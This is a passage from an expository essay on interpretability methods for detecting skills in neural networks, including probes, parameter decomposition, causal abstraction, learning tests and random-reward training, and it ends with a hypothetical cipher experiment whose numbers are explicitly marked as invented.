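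A probe can have high selectivity even if it computes the label itself. Suppose an activation holds two digits, such as 7 and 8, that the network has not added. A linear probe for the carry can add them and check whether the total is above 9.5, which gives the right answer for all 100 pairs of digits. If a control task gave each pair a random label, the same probe would do only a little better than guessing, so its selectivity would be high even though the network had not computed the carry. Running the probe on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did for Othello, could expose this, because the probe might succeed there too.

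A control task, which trains the probe on random labels, cannot reveal a missed skill. Researchers studying the Othello network could not have learned from such a test that they should label the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

### Networks with a known procedure

To measure how often a method misses a procedure, researchers need networks whose procedures they already know. David Lindner and colleagues (2023) built a tool called Tracr for this. A person writes a short program, for example one that counts how many times each letter has appeared, and Tracr converts it into the weights of a transformer without any training. The program determines every intermediate quantity and where the network stores it, so if a probe can't find one of these quantities, researchers know the probe missed it.

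Researchers could also use such networks to test for false alarms. They could compile two networks that add correctly, one by carrying from column to column and the other by looking up stored answers. A method for detecting carrying should detect it only in the first.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a probe that works on them may still fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers by Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, reduces this problem by using trained networks, whose weights look more like those of an ordinary model. Part of the training signal pushes chosen components to respond to interventions as a given program would, and keeps the other components from affecting the output. Both approaches require a procedure that someone can write as a program, such as carrying digits in addition, so they can't test a probe for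 a skill like writing idiomatic French.

### Methods aimed at the weights

Since the transformation rule is in the weights, several methods look for skills there. Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) used *grafting* to find which weights hold what a model learnt when researchers trained it further on a task. Each weight in the grafted model is

base value + *m* × (trained value − base value),

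where *m* is 1 for the weights in the graft and 0 for all others. The researchers search for a small set of weights that gives the base model most of the trained model's performance. Panigrahi and colleagues found that a tiny share of the weights was enough.

Grafting locates what training changed, which may be less than the whole skill. The base model might already have been able to do the task, which research on function vectors suggests is common. Training might then have added only a switch that turns this ability on. If a good prompt or a function vector makes the base model perform the task, the graft probably contains the switch.

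*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses *parameter decomposition*, which doesn't need a second model for comparison. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into several lists of the same length, called *components*, that add up to the original. Each component is meant to correspond to one mechanism, and only a few should be needed for any one input.

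An invented layer with four weights illustrates why this can work where studying single weights fails. It takes in two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs 2*x* + *y* and *x* + 2*y*. Its weights are the sum of two components:

| Component | First output | Second output | Result for (1, 1) | Result for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5*x* + 1.5*y* | 1.5*x* + 1.5*y* | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| B | 0.5*x* − 0.5*y* | −0.5*x* + 0.5*y* | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
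| Whole layer | 2*x* + *y* | *x* + 2*y* | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |

Component A alone produces the output for the input (1, 1), and component B alone produces it for (1, −1). Both mechanisms use all four weights, so setting any one weight to zero would damage both. Removing component B disables only the mechanism for (1, −1).

Finding components in a real network is harder. The original method estimated each component's importance from gradients, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) argues that gradients are often a poor guide to what a component causes. It proposes a replacement, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops the approach further. In this later version, training favours components that add up to the network's full set of weights. It also favours components that can be divided so that, for each input, the network needs only some of them and can do without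 the rest.

The results are candidate mechanisms, and researchers still have to work out what each one does. Chalmers points out that the weights would also store standing beliefs, so a component may hold a fact instead of part of a skill. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare the component's effects over many inputs. Removing a component that stores a fact about one capital city should affect questions about that city, while removing one that carries digits in addition should affect every sum with a carry.

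Researchers can look for the rule in the network's computation by using *transcoders*, which Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda described in 2024. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has only a few units active at a time, but it learns to predict a processing step's output from its input instead of reproducing an activation. Each unit therefore links a pattern in the input to a contribution to the output, which is closer to a rule than a list of active features. But a transcoder is a fitted substitute for the original step and could produce similar outputs in a different way. Researchers can check whether the links are real by intervening on the original network.

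### When a mapping can fit any network

*Causal abstraction* tests a whole procedure at once. Researchers write the procedure as a program with named intermediate quantities and find a map from the network's activations to those quantities. They then copy the part of an activation that represents one quantity from one run into another, and check whether the network's output changes as the program's would. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases where it does.

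This test is less reliable for a skill when the map is flexible enough to carry out the procedure itself rather than only read the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, if a network solves a task, a sufficiently flexible map can make any program for that task fit the network perfectly, whatever procedure the network actually uses. Their assumptions include that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that would produce it. Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activation, compute what the program would do after the swap, and supply an activation that leads to that output.

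The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that cannot. In one experiment, language models read sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the models had to supply the name "Juana". The program that the researchers tried to match to the models had one intermediate quantity, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the program matched models with random weights perfectly, even though those models cannot do the task. With linear maps, the accuracy of the match followed the models' accuracy on the task more closely through training, though it was sometimes higher.

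The flexible map did well on new sentences with names from its own training data, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose the problem. It failed on sentences with names it had not been trained on. Researchers can therefore guard against this problem by testing on sentences with new names and by trying the same map on a network with random weights.

Allowing only linear maps is another protection, but it would miss a quantity that the network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a quantity with a confirmed causal role in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have nonlinear representations. Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps and recommend deciding case by case.

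### Learning a related task

If a network's skill rests on a general understanding of some domain, it should learn related tasks quickly and generalise correctly from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called an *inductive-bias probe*. The researchers train the network briefly on a new task and examine its outputs on inputs that the training didn't cover, rather than fitting a classifier to its activations.

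For example, a network might read moves along a line, starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few sequences. If the network tracks position, it should give those two sequences the same label, and it should often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions. Repeating this with many sets of random labels shows which sequences the network treats as equivalent.

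Their main experiment used simulated planets. A transformer with 109 million weights learnt to predict orbits from 10 million sequences, each describing a different solar system, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

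where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. With more training data, the researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

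The network predicted orbits very well, so it clearly had a skill. The failed test suggests only that the skill did not rest on Newton's quantities in a form the new training could use. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the reason to how the network received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Each token was represented by a list of numbers, which was random at the start of training. Even after training, a linear probe on these lists accounted for only 86% of the variation in the coordinate. Without accurate positions, the network could not work out distances accurately, and so could not work out forces.

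Liu and colleagues then gave new networks the coordinates directly, on a simpler task with one planet, and varied how many earlier positions each network could see. The table shows the share of variation that the best linear probe explained.

| Positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of its elliptical orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

They conclude that the first network calculates forces, as Newton did, while the second fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done. The second network predicted orbits more accurately. A researcher who probed it only for force would have missed its method, and might have taken the score of about 90% to mean it had partly learnt the right one. The evidence comes only from probes, without interventions, so it doesn't show that either network uses the quantity the probe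 read.

The learning test and the usual probes can also disagree. Vafa and colleagues found that transformers trained on Othello did not generalise according to the board. They often treated different boards as equivalent if the same moves were legal on both. Yet Nanda and colleagues changed another Othello network's moves by editing its internal representation of the board. Both results could hold for one network, because new training need not build on everything the network already computes. A learning test measures what a network can transfer to a new task, so it may miss a skill that the network has but cannot transfer.

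### Rewards that carry no information

Training a network to find out what it can do has a drawback, since the training may teach it the skill. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoid teaching it through the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Mao and colleagues decide each reward by the equivalent of a coin toss. If *R* is the reward, *C* is whether the answer is correct, *X* is the question and *H* is everything that has happened in training so far, then

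*I*(*R*; *C* | *H*, *X*) = 0,

where *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another. If the model still improves, it cannot have learnt from the rewards which answers were right.

They applied this to OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers released copies from many stages of training. On simple arithmetic problems, the results changed with the stage:

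- After 34 billion tokens, the model gained almost nothing from 500 steps of training, even when the rewards went to correct answers.
- After 3,896 billion tokens, rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 percentage points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3.
- Soon after a further stage of training on more selective data had begun, random rewards raised its accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

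In the last case, an accuracy of 13.5% would have been a poor guide to what the model was close to being able to do. But the eight runs varied widely, and four of them reached 59% to 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10.

The prompts also mattered. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. The model had no problems to practise on in either case, so the instruction must have triggered behaviour it already had. However, the 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires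 the correct answers, so the average over all runs is a fairer measure.

If a model improves when trained with random rewards, that is evidence that it already had the skill but did not use it reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial, such as a steadier way of producing answers. The method doesn't locate the skill or identify the procedure. A model that fails to improve may still have the skill, since random rewards can also reinforce mistakes.

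### Four copies of one model

None of these tests directly compares a truth probe's score with a model's skill. An experiment to do this could start with four identical copies of a language model and a cipher it has not seen. The cipher and all the numbers below are invented.

The Heron cipher works on five-letter words. It moves the five letters forward in the alphabet by 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5 places, so "house" becomes "kpyuj". Each copy receives the same amount of further training, with unrelated text making up any difference:

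- The *descriptions* copy reads explanations of the rule, such as "the Heron cipher moves the third letter forward four places", but never sees an enciphered word.
- The *examples* copy sees thousands of pairs such as "house" and "kpyuj", labelled as Heron cipher, but never reads an explanation.
- The *both* copy gets descriptions and examples.
- The *neither* copy gets only unrelated text.

The researchers train a truth probe for each copy on ordinary facts that all four copies know, because a probe trained on statements about the cipher could learn the rule from the labels. They then test each probe on new statements about the cipher, such as "the Heron cipher moves the third letter forward two places", half of which are false. They also ask each copy to encipher new words without writing out any steps, because a copy that could write them out might recite the description and follow it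 like a beginner.

| Copy | Truth probe on statements about the cipher | New words enciphered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 92% | 4% |
| Examples | 52% | 95% |
| Both | 93% | 96% |
| Neither | 50% | 0% |

We would conclude that the probe misses the skill if it gives nearly the same score to the examples copy, which can encipher, and the neither copy, which can't, and also fails to distinguish the descriptions copy from the both copy. The probe must also succeed on the descriptions copy, which shows that a probe trained on ordinary facts can work on statements about ciphers.

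Other results would not show a missed skill. If the probe scored 55% on the descriptions copy, it would probably have failed to transfer to the new subject, and its low score on the examples copy would mean little. If the examples copy enciphered only 6% of words correctly, it would not have learnt the skill. If the probe scored 90% on the examples copy, that copy would have worked out the rule in a form it could use to judge statements. This could happen, since Betley and colleagues found that some models could describe behaviour they had learnt only from examples. If the probe had a partial result, such as 70%, the researchers would need several sets of copies to tell it apart from chance variation in training.

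The clearest pattern would show that the probe missed the skill, but it would not settle the philosophical question. An intellectualist could still reply, as with the patients with amnesia, that the examples copy knows the relevant fact but cannot connect it to sentences about the cipher.

### Removing the facts and removing the skill

The both copy has the facts and the skill, so the researchers can try to remove each without the other. They first erase the truth direction, as Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT. Separately, they use patching or parameter decomposition to find the components that do the enciphering, and switch them off. For comparison, they also remove the same number of random directions or components. The invented results are:

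| Change to the both copy | Truth probe | Enciphering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 96% |
| Erase the truth direction | 51% | 95% |
| Erase random directions | 92% | 95% |
| Switch off the enciphering components | 91% | 3% |
| Switch off random components | 92% | 93% |

Neuropsychologists call this a *double dissociation*, because each ability survives the loss of the other. A single dissociation would be weaker evidence, because if enciphering failed after some damage while the truth probe still worked, enciphering might simply be more fragile.

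Different results would suggest that the skill and the truth direction are connected. If erasing the truth direction ruined enciphering but erasing random directions did not, enciphering might depend on how the copy classifies statements about the rule. If switching off the enciphering components lowered the probe's score, the copy might classify a statement by enciphering a word and checking the result. In that case, the truth probe would be detecting something that depends on the skill, even though its label concerns a fact.

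Erasing the truth direction is a seriously limited test because that direction records whether a statement is true, not its content. A copy that lost this direction could still hold the information that the third letter moves four places and use it to encipher. The information might also remain in a nonlinear form, or the copy might have used it at an earlier layer.

Changing the rule would be a better test than erasing the truth direction. Researchers could edit the weights of the "both" copy so that it treats "the third letter moves forward five places" as true, much as Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If enciphering depends on the stated rule, the copy should now turn "house" into "kpzuj". If it still outputs "kpyuj", it has a separate mechanism for enciphering. The reverse test would train the copy on new examples that use a shift of five and check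 whether the truth probe's scores for statements about the rule change.

After finding that the truth probe misses the skill, the researchers could look for a probe that detects part of it, such as the number of places the network is about to shift a letter. In the Heron cipher, though, the letter's position in the word determines this number, so a probe could succeed by reading the position. To separate the two, the researchers could teach the examples copy a second cipher with different shifts. Then, while the copy enciphers the "u" in "house", they could replace the activation for a shift of four with one for a shift of two. If the copy wrote "w" instead of "y", and the same change worked for other letters, they would have found an intermediate quantity that the skill uses and the truth probe missed.
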